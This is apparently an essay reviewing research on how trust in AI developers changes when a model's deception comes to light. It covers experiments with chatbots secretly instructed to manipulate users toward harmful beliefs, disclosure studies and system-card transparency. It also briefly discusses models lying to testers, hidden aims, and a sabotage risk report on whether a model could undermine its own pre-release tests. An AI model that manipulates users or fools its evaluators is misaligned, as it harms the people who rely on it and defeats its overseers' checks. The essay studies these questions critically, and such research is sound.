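Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, measured trust before and after such a reveal. They recruited 488 American adults online, who asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot had hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. It might, for example, nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 participants, a program called DISARM displayed a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the program labelled each manipulative message, and participants could open an explanation of the tactic and the motive behind it.

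Participants rated how true a relevant statement was, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

Warnings would probably work less well outside the laboratory. DISARM could label the tactics only because the chatbot wrote down its plan before each reply, and a dishonest developer would not hand over such a record. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with human readers' labels. They also didn't test the warnings on an honest chatbot, so it is unclear whether the warnings helped people tell good advice from bad, which would be calibrated trust, or would have made them doubt any labelled advice.

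The warnings lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's character more than their ratings of its skill. Before the researchers revealed the manipulation to everyone in a debriefing, the unwarned group rated the chatbot 4.59 out of 7 for being ethical, and the warned group rated it 2.81. The ratings for being capable were 5.09 and 4.09, and trust in its good intentions was 5.02 and 3.51. People who knew about the manipulation while it was happening seem to have treated it mainly as an integrity violation.

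But few of them confronted the chatbot about it. They questioned its motives in 4.6% of their messages and disputed its claims in 28.4%. Another 40.5% of messages showed no resistance, but that count covers whole conversations, including messages sent before the first warning appeared.

In the debriefing, participants learned the chatbot's hidden aim and that the researchers had told it to manipulate them. They then rated its advice out of 7 again.

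| Rating of the advice | Unwarned, before debriefing | Unwarned, after | Warned, before debriefing | Warned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Both groups thought less of the advice after the debriefing. The unwarned group changed its mind more about accuracy, balance and bias, as expected, since it was hearing the news for the first time. But on every measure, the unwarned group still thought better of the advice after the debriefing than the warned group had before it.

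One possible reason is that the warned group had seen the manipulation marked up line by line, while the others heard about it in general terms and had to reinterpret the conversation from memory. People may also be reluctant to reject advice that has already changed their minds. If the same happens outside the laboratory, a developer that admits a deception months later will undo less of the damage than it would have prevented by warning people at the time.

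Smith and colleagues also asked about AI assistants in general, once before the conversation and once after the debriefing.

| Belief about AI assistants in general (out of 7) | Unwarned, before conversation | Unwarned, after debriefing | Warned, before conversation | Warned, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 | 5.04 | 5.22 | 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.61 | 4.18 |
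| They are honest about their aims | 5.03 | 4.52 | 4.83 | 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without checking | 3.29 | 2.99 | 3.47 | 3.07 |

Both groups became less convinced that AI assistants in general are competent and honest, and less willing to act without checking. The warned group also became less convinced that assistants are benevolent, meaning that they have users' best interests in mind. The unwarned group's fall on that question was too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps the repeated explanations of the chatbot's motives led people to wonder about the motives of other systems.

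These falls in general trust were modest, between 0.2 and 0.6 points where they were statistically significant. The procedure may also have caused part of them. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how answers would have changed after an ordinary conversation. Participants had also just read an account of how the chatbot had manipulated them, and some may have given the answer that the account seemed to suggest.

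### Whether trust comes back

None of these experiments tested whether an adviser could win back trust after a deception. Psychologists have studied this more thoroughly between people. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) used a game with several rounds, in which participants could keep a sum of money or pass it to a partner. Money they passed grew, and the partner could then share it or keep it all. The partner kept all the money in early rounds and shared it in later ones. Some partners had also lied about what they would do.

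Participants who had experienced only the selfish behaviour came to trust the partner again after a run of fair rounds, and they did so faster if the partner promised to change. This counts against the idea that broken trust is always hard to mend. Participants who had also been lied to never fully recovered their trust, even after a promise, an apology and the same fair behaviour. The partner had been equally selfish towards both groups, so the lies must have caused the lasting damage. A game of a few rounds can't show whether the distrust was permanent or would have faded after a long enough honest record, as it does in the Bayesian illustration of slow recovery.

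What the offender says also matters, and the best response depends on the offence. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed people a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. In one version the accusation was that the accountant had not known the tax rules (a competence violation), and in the other that the accountant had filed the return incorrectly on purpose to please a client (an integrity violation). An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial worked better when it was about integrity.

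The usual explanation is that people think even a capable person can fail once, but take a single dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character. An apology for dishonesty therefore does more harm by admitting guilt than it does good by expressing regret. But when evidence of guilt emerged later, people who had heard an apology trusted the accountant more than those who had heard a denial.

If people judge companies in the same way, developers have an incentive to lie about having misled the public. A company that has concealed the results of a safety test will do better for a while by denying it, and the denial will hurt the company only if a document or a former employee proves the charge. When the cause of a failure is unclear, the company can gain by calling a deception a technical fault and apologising for that. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues rated honest error and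 deliberate deception as about equally likely, so they would have had little basis for rejecting that explanation.

Experiments with robots show that some of these findings carry over to machines. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after several mistakes, and denial was the least effective. Denial also did worse than apology after competence violations between people. The experiment did not test integrity violations, because the robot made mistakes but did not lie.

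A robot's apology may also mean less to people than a person's. Ryan and Bryson both hold that a machine cannot be held responsible for harm. On that view, its apology is only a phrase that its programmers chose. The developer could offer compensation or a corrected product, but participants in these experiments usually hear only from the machine.

### How far distrust spreads

The fall in general trust that Smith and colleagues found is one sign of spillover. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested spillover directly in *The AI Double Standard* and compared AI with people. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In the bad version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted everyone else's work. In the neutral version, the assistant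 installed ordinary software and did the job. People who read the bad version thought worse of the assistant and also of chatbot or human assistants in general, whichever kind they had read about. The spillover was about the same for chatbots and humans.

In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about AIs in general and humans in general. Bad behaviour by an AI still lowered people's opinion of all AIs, but bad behaviour by a human no longer affected their opinion of humanity. The paper's title refers to this double standard, although readers judged Ezal itself less harshly when it was an AI.

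Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike because AIs are an outgroup. Another explanation is that people have met thousands of humans and far fewer AI systems, so a single bad example should change their view of AI more. That would be reasonable under Bayes' rule and not require a double standard. It would also explain why the effect spread equally in the first experiment, since most people have probably met few personal assistants, human or AI.

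The study is weaker evidence about trust than about moral judgement. Participants rated how likely the assistants were to do good and bad things, such as saving someone in danger or breaking the law against orders, and how much moral concern the assistants deserved. The likelihood ratings are close to judgements of integrity, but someone may think that AIs in general are capable of bad behaviour and still trust the one they use for spreadsheets.

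In 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, summarised by Manoli and colleagues, more than 3,000 people read about wrong decisions in welfare programmes. When an AI had made the mistake, they thought worse of other AI systems with similar duties. The equivalent effect for human officials was smaller. A benefits office that introduces a reliable system may therefore lose trust because a different system failed elsewhere. The AI systems in these experiments made errors but didn't deceive anyone, so distrust seems able to spread without any sign of dishonesty.

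Whether it is reasonable to generalise depends on what the systems have in common. Two chatbots that run on the same model may well share a fault, while two from rival companies may have had different training and safety tests. The stories in these experiments gave readers little information for judging this. An unnamed welfare system has no reputation, and the name Ezal doesn't identify a manufacturer. The Axios Harris ranking suggests that people who know the companies distinguish between them. Spillover could therefore be smaller when news reports name the developer, though reactions to real scandals, including investors' reactions, are better evidence of this than stories about fictional assistants.

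Almost none of this research measured trust in developers. Jones and colleagues asked about the adviser, Lit and colleagues about the chatbot, Smith and colleagues about one chatbot and AI assistants in general, and Manoli and colleagues about assistants, AIs and humans. Some of the research that Manoli and colleagues review suggests that blame can move from a machine to the people behind it. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment with 513 participants, people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation when a risky decision led to harm. Stuart and Kneer argue that people look for someone else to hold responsible, such as the system's creator. In other studies, people blamed service robots for mistakes less than they blamed the firms that had deployed them. If people react similarly to chatbots, ratings of a chatbot could understate the damage to its maker, although blame differs from distrust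 and the firm that deploys a system often did not build it.

The most realistic of these experiments were also badly suited to measuring trust in developers, because the researchers had arranged the deception themselves. Jones and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Smith and colleagues used one from Google, and Lit and colleagues retrained one from Meta. All three teams told participants afterwards that the misleading advice was a deliberate part of the study. A participant who then trusted OpenAI, Google or Meta less would have been blaming the company for something the researchers did.

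## Experiments on whether disclosure builds trust

Whether disclosure builds trust depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot has been misleading users. If it announces this, people may trust it less than if it had kept quiet, because they learn something bad that they might never have found out. They may still trust it more than if they had read the same news in a newspaper. Most experiments compare disclosure with silence, which measures how much the bad news reduces trust. Few measure how much trust a company gains by announcing the news itself rather than having someone else report it.

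### The cost of admitting to AI use

The best-known experiments are about people who use AI, not companies that build it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in each one people put less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's own account, gives three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

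Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell among participants who knew AI well and used it often. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the same experiments, reports that the decline was smaller among people with a positive view of AI.

In a follow-up experiment in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a notice from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Some participants saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the disclosure group and 2.81 in the other, a difference of 15%. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's ratings vary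 anyway, and measured against that variation, the difference was 0.46 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the disclosure group would trust the director less than a random member of the other group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations.

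Schilke and Reimann explain the fall by a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving properly for their role. In their account, people first notice that using AI is unusual for the job, then wonder whether the person is making an effort and whether the work expresses the person's own judgement. Participants who saw the disclosure rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic, and those ratings were associated with lower trust. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish that one led to another, because they measured these perceptions without varying them. Participants who disliked the director for using a chatbot to fire people might have rated him lower on every measure for that reason.

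The researchers' other evidence for this explanation comes from written interviews about a manager who used ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of 130 people, 76 had concerns. But the wording of the questions strongly suggested the answers. People wrote mostly about sincerity when asked about moral legitimacy, which the researchers had defined as doing the right thing and being sincere. Cognitive legitimacy was defined as common practice, and people replied that using ChatGPT was not common practice.

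Schilke told Ober that openness may earn some trust, but that the penalty for what it reveals can be larger. The warehouse results fit this. The fall in perceived commitment accounted for an estimated 0.63 points of lost trust, but trust fell by only 0.43 points in total. So among participants who thought the director equally committed, those who had seen the disclosure would be expected to trust him 0.2 points more. That difference could easily be chance in so small a sample, but it is what one would expect if openness itself earned some trust.

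A study of video games suggests that customers also see AI use as a sign of low effort. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) analysed 508,192 reviews on Steam, an online shop that has required games studios to report AI-generated content since January 2024. Players recommended games with the AI label less often than games that used procedural generation, an older way of creating levels and landscapes by algorithm. In reviews that mentioned AI, players took it as a sign that the studio had invested little in the game. But the AI games may just have been worse, as their average price was $10.23, compared with $14.70 for the other group. The comparison also includes no games known to have used AI without disclosing it.

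The history of procedural generation is more encouraging for people who disclose AI use. When *No Man's Sky* came out in 2016 with 18 quintillion generated planets, players complained that its landscapes were repetitive and meaningless. After years of improvements, it won an award in 2025 for the best ongoing game, and players now expect procedural generation in some genres. Schilke and Reimann likewise think that the penalty for disclosing AI use may fade as the practice becomes normal. People may get used to professors who grade with AI, but they seem less likely to trust AI developers just as much if they come to expect chatbots to mislead them.

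### Detail, disclaimers and suspicion

How much a disclosure reduces trust may depend on how detailed it is. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people around a research campus to read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without disclosure. In two later sessions, one group saw a single line about AI use above each article. The other saw a paragraph that listed what AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors.

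| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in the news outlet (out of 15) | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Articles for which readers checked the source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Scores on the trust questionnaire fell clearly only for lifestyle articles with a detailed disclosure. Trust in the outlet hardly changed, which matters here because the outlet is the experiment's closest equivalent to a company. Subscriptions fell significantly only when readers saw a detailed disclosure that AI had written most of the text, and the percentages imply that this result rests on 18 people.

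The detailed disclosures also described more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph said that AI had helped with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have been reacting to AI's larger role rather than to the length of the explanation. A developer would face the same problem, since a fuller account of how its model deceived people gives readers more to object to.

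Because the session without disclosures always came first, practice or tiredness could also explain some of the differences. A few readers said they had checked a source only because it was their last article. Prajod and colleagues also excluded from the analysis six people who had missed or skipped at least one disclosure despite instructions to read it. The proportion of people who miss or skip disclosures would presumably be much higher outside a laboratory.

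Bashir and colleagues take trust to mean checking sources less often. By that measure, even the one-line disclosures lowered trust, though the questionnaire showed no fall. However, more readers said they checked sources out of interest (22) than because of trust (19). If disclosure does lead people to check more, that may be good, since an article written largely by AI probably deserves more checking. Of the 34 readers in the analysis, 22 preferred the detailed version, and people can reasonably want information that makes them more cautious.

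Prajod and colleagues show that a brief disclosure need not reduce trust, at least in news. Results also differ between fields. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reviews experiments in which disclosure lowered trust in news but had mixed effects in advertising. The participants were American, Dutch or British, so it is unclear how people would react to disclosure in countries such as India or Nigeria, where trust in ChatGPT is much higher.

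Saying nothing does not protect people from suspicion either. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with training in machine learning to rate summaries of research papers. Humans wrote some of the summaries, a language model wrote others, and the rest were human texts that the model had edited. Readers couldn't reliably tell which were which and rated the edited ones highest, but their ratings still depended on who they believed had written the text. An author who never uses AI can therefore lose credibility because a reader wrongly suspects that they did. An AI company that reports no deception may meet the same suspicion if the public assumes that all models deceive.

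A general disclaimer is a much weaker form of disclosure, because it warns that a system may be wrong without identifying any fault. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that such disclaimers can backfire by making AI look honest, but the evidence is thin. In an exploratory study, 52 people rated short pieces of advice on finance, medicine and AI, with or without a disclaimer. One participant wrote that a disclaimer increased their confidence by making the AI seem aware of its limitations. The ratings do not show that disclaimers raised trust, and a disclaimer's position and boldness had no significant effect on how much people felt it had influenced them. That measure of influence is also doubtful, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 from those who saw one in bold.

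Still, the effect Todkar describes would be a problem if it were common. The man who asked about ibuprofen would see the same disclaimer beneath a correct answer and a dangerous one. If the disclaimer made the chatbot seem more honest, he would trust both answers more, and his trust would be no better calibrated.

### Frank news about vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide how openly to discuss the drawbacks of vaccines they wanted people to take. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues studied this in preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Frank information about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance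 did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it reduced their trust and made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

So the same message can raise trust and lower acceptance. Mayer and colleagues' model allows for this because, in it, people act only if their trust exceeds the risk they see. Suppose a woman's trust in the health authority is 6 and the risk she sees in the vaccine is 5 on the same scale, so she decides to take it. The authority then tells her plainly about a side effect. Its honesty raises her trust to 7, but the risk she sees rises to 8, so she declines. Anyone who looked only at vaccination figures would wrongly conclude that the authority had lost her trust.

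The result also counts against the idea that acceptance results only from trust. Siegrist's model, in which trust affects acceptance by changing how people see risks and benefits, can explain the result only because people also learn about risks directly. Poortinga and Pidgeon's account fits the result less well, because a general feeling for or against vaccines should move both answers in the same direction.

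Disclosure does not always reduce acceptance. In a British experiment with 2,097 people, detailed information about COVID-19 vaccines, including clinical trial results, had no significant effect on people's intention to get vaccinated or their concern about side effects. The effect of disclosure probably depends largely on how bad the information is. Trial results for an effective vaccine are mostly good news, so an authority risks little by publishing them.

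*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were wary of the COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who already distrust vaccines may look for someone to blame. Still, it suggests that a disclosure has to be understandable as well as complete. O'Neill similarly objects to institutions that publish reports nobody can follow.

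### Speaking first

Lawyers and corporate-crisis researchers use the term "stealing thunder" for admitting bad news before an opponent can reveal it. In theory, people find a statement more believable if it goes against the speaker's interest. The speaker can also explain what happened before anyone else does, and the public already knows the story by the time a critic tells it.

Schilke and Reimann's 2025 experiments support disclosure in one respect, because trust fell further when a third party revealed that someone had used AI than when the person disclosed it. Schilke told Ober that exposure was the worst possible outcome for trust. The researchers' University of Arizona article, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, describes a choice between a likely backlash now and a worse one later if someone finds out.

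For a company that cares only about its reputation, whether to disclose depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 18%, as it did among the investors, and exposure would lower it by 30%, a figure invented for illustration. The expected loss of trust from staying silent is then 30% multiplied by the chance of exposure, so disclosure is better only if that chance is above 18/30, or 60%. If exposure would lower trust by 60% instead, the threshold falls to 30%.

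This gives a company a selfish reason to stay silent about faults that nobody else is likely to find. Telling companies that honesty benefits them will not change that, because it may not benefit them when a fault is well hidden. Stronger outside checks would change it, because they raise the chance of exposure. Schilke and Reimann similarly argue that unless the authorities enforce compulsory disclosure, only those who comply lose trust.

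Another reason for caution about the extra penalty for exposure is that people exposed by others have usually also kept quiet, so observers learn both that they used AI and that they hid it. Trust might fall just as far if someone confessed after hiding it for a year. If a journalist revealed a fault on the day a company discovered it, the company would have hidden nothing and might suffer no extra penalty. The experiments do not show whether trust falls less because people disclose before someone else does or because they disclose soon after finding out.

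### When a developer reports its own model's deception

In the Arizona experiments, disclosure lowered trust, but in the vaccine experiments it raised trust. One likely reason for the difference is that a designer who admits to using AI is disclosing her own conduct, whereas the health authorities were disclosing the drawbacks of a vaccine made by drug companies. People could therefore trust the authorities more even if they thought less of the vaccine.

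An AI developer that reports its model's deception is in between, because the fault is in the product but the developer made it. If its tests caught the model lying before release, the company can present itself as vigilant. The public might reward that, as White and Eiser's respondents rewarded managers who were open about false alarms. If the model misled customers for months, the company has to admit that it had poor control over something it was selling. And if managers knew at the time, the company is admitting its own dishonesty. The accountant in Kim and colleagues' experiment did worse by apologising for deliberate wrongdoing than by denying it, at least until the evidence came out.

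Schilke and Reimann's explanation of the penalty does not carry over well to developers. Their participants suspected people of avoiding effort, but people don't think a developer is lazy because its model lied to a tester. One part that might apply is the idea that people react most strongly to what is unusual. If they do, the first company to publish a frank account of its model's deception may lose more trust than later ones, and a rule that made every developer report such findings would reduce the loss for each.

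Participants in these experiments also read the disclosure themselves, whereas few members of the public read system cards. Most people who hear about a deception will hear about it from a journalist, possibly under a headline that does not mention who discovered it. They may then think someone else exposed the company. Some may suspect the company of advertising how clever its model is.

Companies also choose what to disclose, and people know this. A developer might report ten harmless deceptions and withhold a serious one. In an experiment, a researcher assigns the disclosure at random, so it carries no information about what else the discloser is hiding. If people suspect a developer of selective reporting, they will trust even a sincere report less than the laboratory results suggest.

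The experiments also differ in other ways from how people deal with AI companies. The warehouse participants were judging an invented stranger after one message and had nothing to lose. Schilke and Reimann expect larger penalties when the stakes are higher or the behaviour is repeated, and they call for experiments that vary both. They also do not know whether their findings hold in established relationships. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years might forgive its maker more easily than a new user would, or might feel more betrayed.

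On balance, the evidence gives a developer little reason to expect that reporting a deception will increase trust in it, but better reason to expect that reporting will do less damage than exposure after a long silence. The vaccine experiments also suggest that vague reassurance is a poor alternative, since it can reduce trust without increasing acceptance. How large these effects would be for an AI company, and how long they would last, is unknown.

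### An experiment that would answer the question

A better experiment would give people time to form a relationship with a developer before anything went wrong. Researchers could set up a chatbot under an invented company name and pay several thousand people to use it for a month on tasks where good answers earned them money. The chatbot would have a real but harmless fault, such as claiming to have checked its sources when it had not. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to learn of the fault in one of four ways.

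| | Company had known for three days | Company had known for three months |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells users | Early disclosure | Late disclosure |
| A journalist tells users | Early exposure | Late exposure |

Four groups would get the news on the same day of the study, in accounts of equal length with the same facts and the same statement of when the company found out. The accounts would differ only in who broke the news and how long the company had stayed silent. A fifth group would hear nothing, so that the researchers could measure how trust changes over the same period without bad news.

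The researchers would ask participants about the company's ability, goodwill and integrity before the news, the day after, and again four and twelve weeks later. They should also record what participants do, such as whether they follow the chatbot's advice, how often they check it, and whether they would let the company store their medical records. Separate questions would cover trust in a rival company and acceptance of such systems, including support for rules that permit them. People who lose trust may be the most likely to drop out, so the researchers would need to pay participants to answer the later questions even if they stopped using the chatbot.

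If people trusted the company more after disclosure than after exposure, even when it had been silent for equally long, speaking first would itself be valuable. If only the length of the silence mattered, people would trust a company that confessed after three months no more than one that a journalist caught after three months. A benefit that was large the next day but gone after twelve weeks would help the company's public relations more than it helped the public. If people trusted the company more after disclosure but stopped using its chatbot, their response would match how people responded to frank news about vaccines.

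To have an 80% chance of detecting that delay lowers trust by 0.2 standard deviations more after exposure than after disclosure, the experiment would need about 780 people in each group at the end, or 3,900 in all. If a quarter of participants dropped out, it would have to start with about 5,200. The vaccine experiments had many more participants, but a month of use would cost far more per person than a short questionnaire. Detecting an overall difference of 0.2 standard deviations between disclosure and exposure would take only about 200 people per group.

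An invented company has no political reputation, famous chief executive or record of scandals, so people's existing attitudes would affect their reaction to the news less than they would for OpenAI or Google. Researchers could repeat the experiment with participants who had first read favourable or unfavourable coverage of the company. They could also tell some participants that a law had required the disclosure. That might make the disclosure seem less generous, but it would give people some assurance that the company had not picked its least damaging fault to disclose.

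## What developers disclose about capabilities and intentions, and who checks it

AI developers publish a great deal about their models, but they choose most of what they disclose, and outsiders can check only part of it. This limits how much anyone can learn from a clean record.

### System cards, risk reports and safety policies

A system card describes a model at its release, and a safety policy sets out what the company will do if its models become dangerous in specified ways.

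Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 assesses the danger that the model might work against the people relying on it. Its argument draws on experience with earlier models, the results of tests before release, and the claim that the model could not have undermined those tests. Critics can challenge each step separately. The last claim matters most, because if a model can fool its testers, their other findings are weak evidence.

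Some companies write much more than others. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page system card for that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies mentioned tests without giving the results. His later review, *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's shorter card stingy by comparison.

Even a long system card may contain claims that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two versions of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Any programmer with a subscription can test Anthropic's claim that the model has improved at coding, and a security researcher can try to get round the safeguards. But neither can easily test what the model could do in biology without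 the safeguards, because the safeguards block those tasks. Readers depend on Anthropic, and on any outside testers it gives access to, for that information.

Some claims also depend on earlier ones. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model shows no new concerning properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) the company had judged very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 similarly concludes that the model does not go beyond the company's most capable one. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over. Outsiders can compare the capabilities of two released models fairly well, but it is much harder for them to check that a model has no hidden aims, and specialists have doubts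 about the tests for this.

Even a precise number can be impossible to assess. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's figure had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then back again. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on how it runs them, but a few points is as large as Astra's whole error rate on this test.

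Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card did not include the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is real or due to chance. If the test had 100 independent questions, a model that scored around 4% could plausibly have a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%, but with 5,000 questions the range would narrow to 3.6% to 4.8%.

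Forlini also found other changes, some of which favoured Astra and some of which raised the scores of Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told her that scores often shift just before a launch because the model and the test settings are still changing. He wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score. This would take little work, and readers would no longer need an internet archive to notice a correction.

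### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of what companies disclose. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that many products can run on. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release.

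Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and most companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored between 26 and 46. Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. IBM's score supports this by showing that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM may have fewer secrets to protect than frontier companies.

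The average had been 58 in 2024, but this fall is hard to interpret because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) deliberately made several indicators stricter. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new, so a company could have lost points without withholding anything it used to publish. Better signs of a real decline are that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and that AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

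For anyone worried about being misled, the results on testing matter more than the total score.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Outside parties it contracts to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
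| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its tests of safeguards | 0 |
| How far its training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

Nearly every company publishes scores that help sell its model, but hardly any let outsiders reproduce them. The last row matters because a model trained on the test questions may be repeating memorized answers rather than working them out. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risk because the results could help people sue them.

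The index gives every indicator equal weight, so a company earns as much for disclosing its water use as for publishing risk tests. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news article, also notes that the scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the models. The scores don't measure honesty either, so a company could earn the point for publishing risk tests with a misleading account of them, if it was detailed enough.

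### A true score that misled readers

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%. A model saturates a test when it scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. A model scores well if it completes the games in few moves compared with human players.

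The figure is genuine. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, reports the same score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But ARC Prize also ran Astra on its standard setup, where the best score was 62.7%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what the model can remember.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model must select which notes to carry forward as it plays. The other uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. Using these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard harness.

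OpenAI has a good case for its own setup. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the test's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves from the record once a game grew long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, so the higher score is a better guide to what a customer will get.

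The problem was that OpenAI's table compared Astra and Sol under different settings. It listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, while OpenAI had changed two settings for Astra. A footnote explained the changes but did not mention that Sol had run without them or that Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions as Sol.

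| Comparison | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's table, with different harnesses | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Standard harness for both | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| OpenAI's memory features for both | 99.9% | Perhaps 22% |

The 22% is a rough estimate that assumes the memory features would multiply Sol's score on the private games by as much as on the public ones. Astra is far ahead in every row, but the change of harness accounts for 37 of the 92 points between the two scores in OpenAI's table. The table may have been just as unfair to Anthropic. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the chip company Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level.

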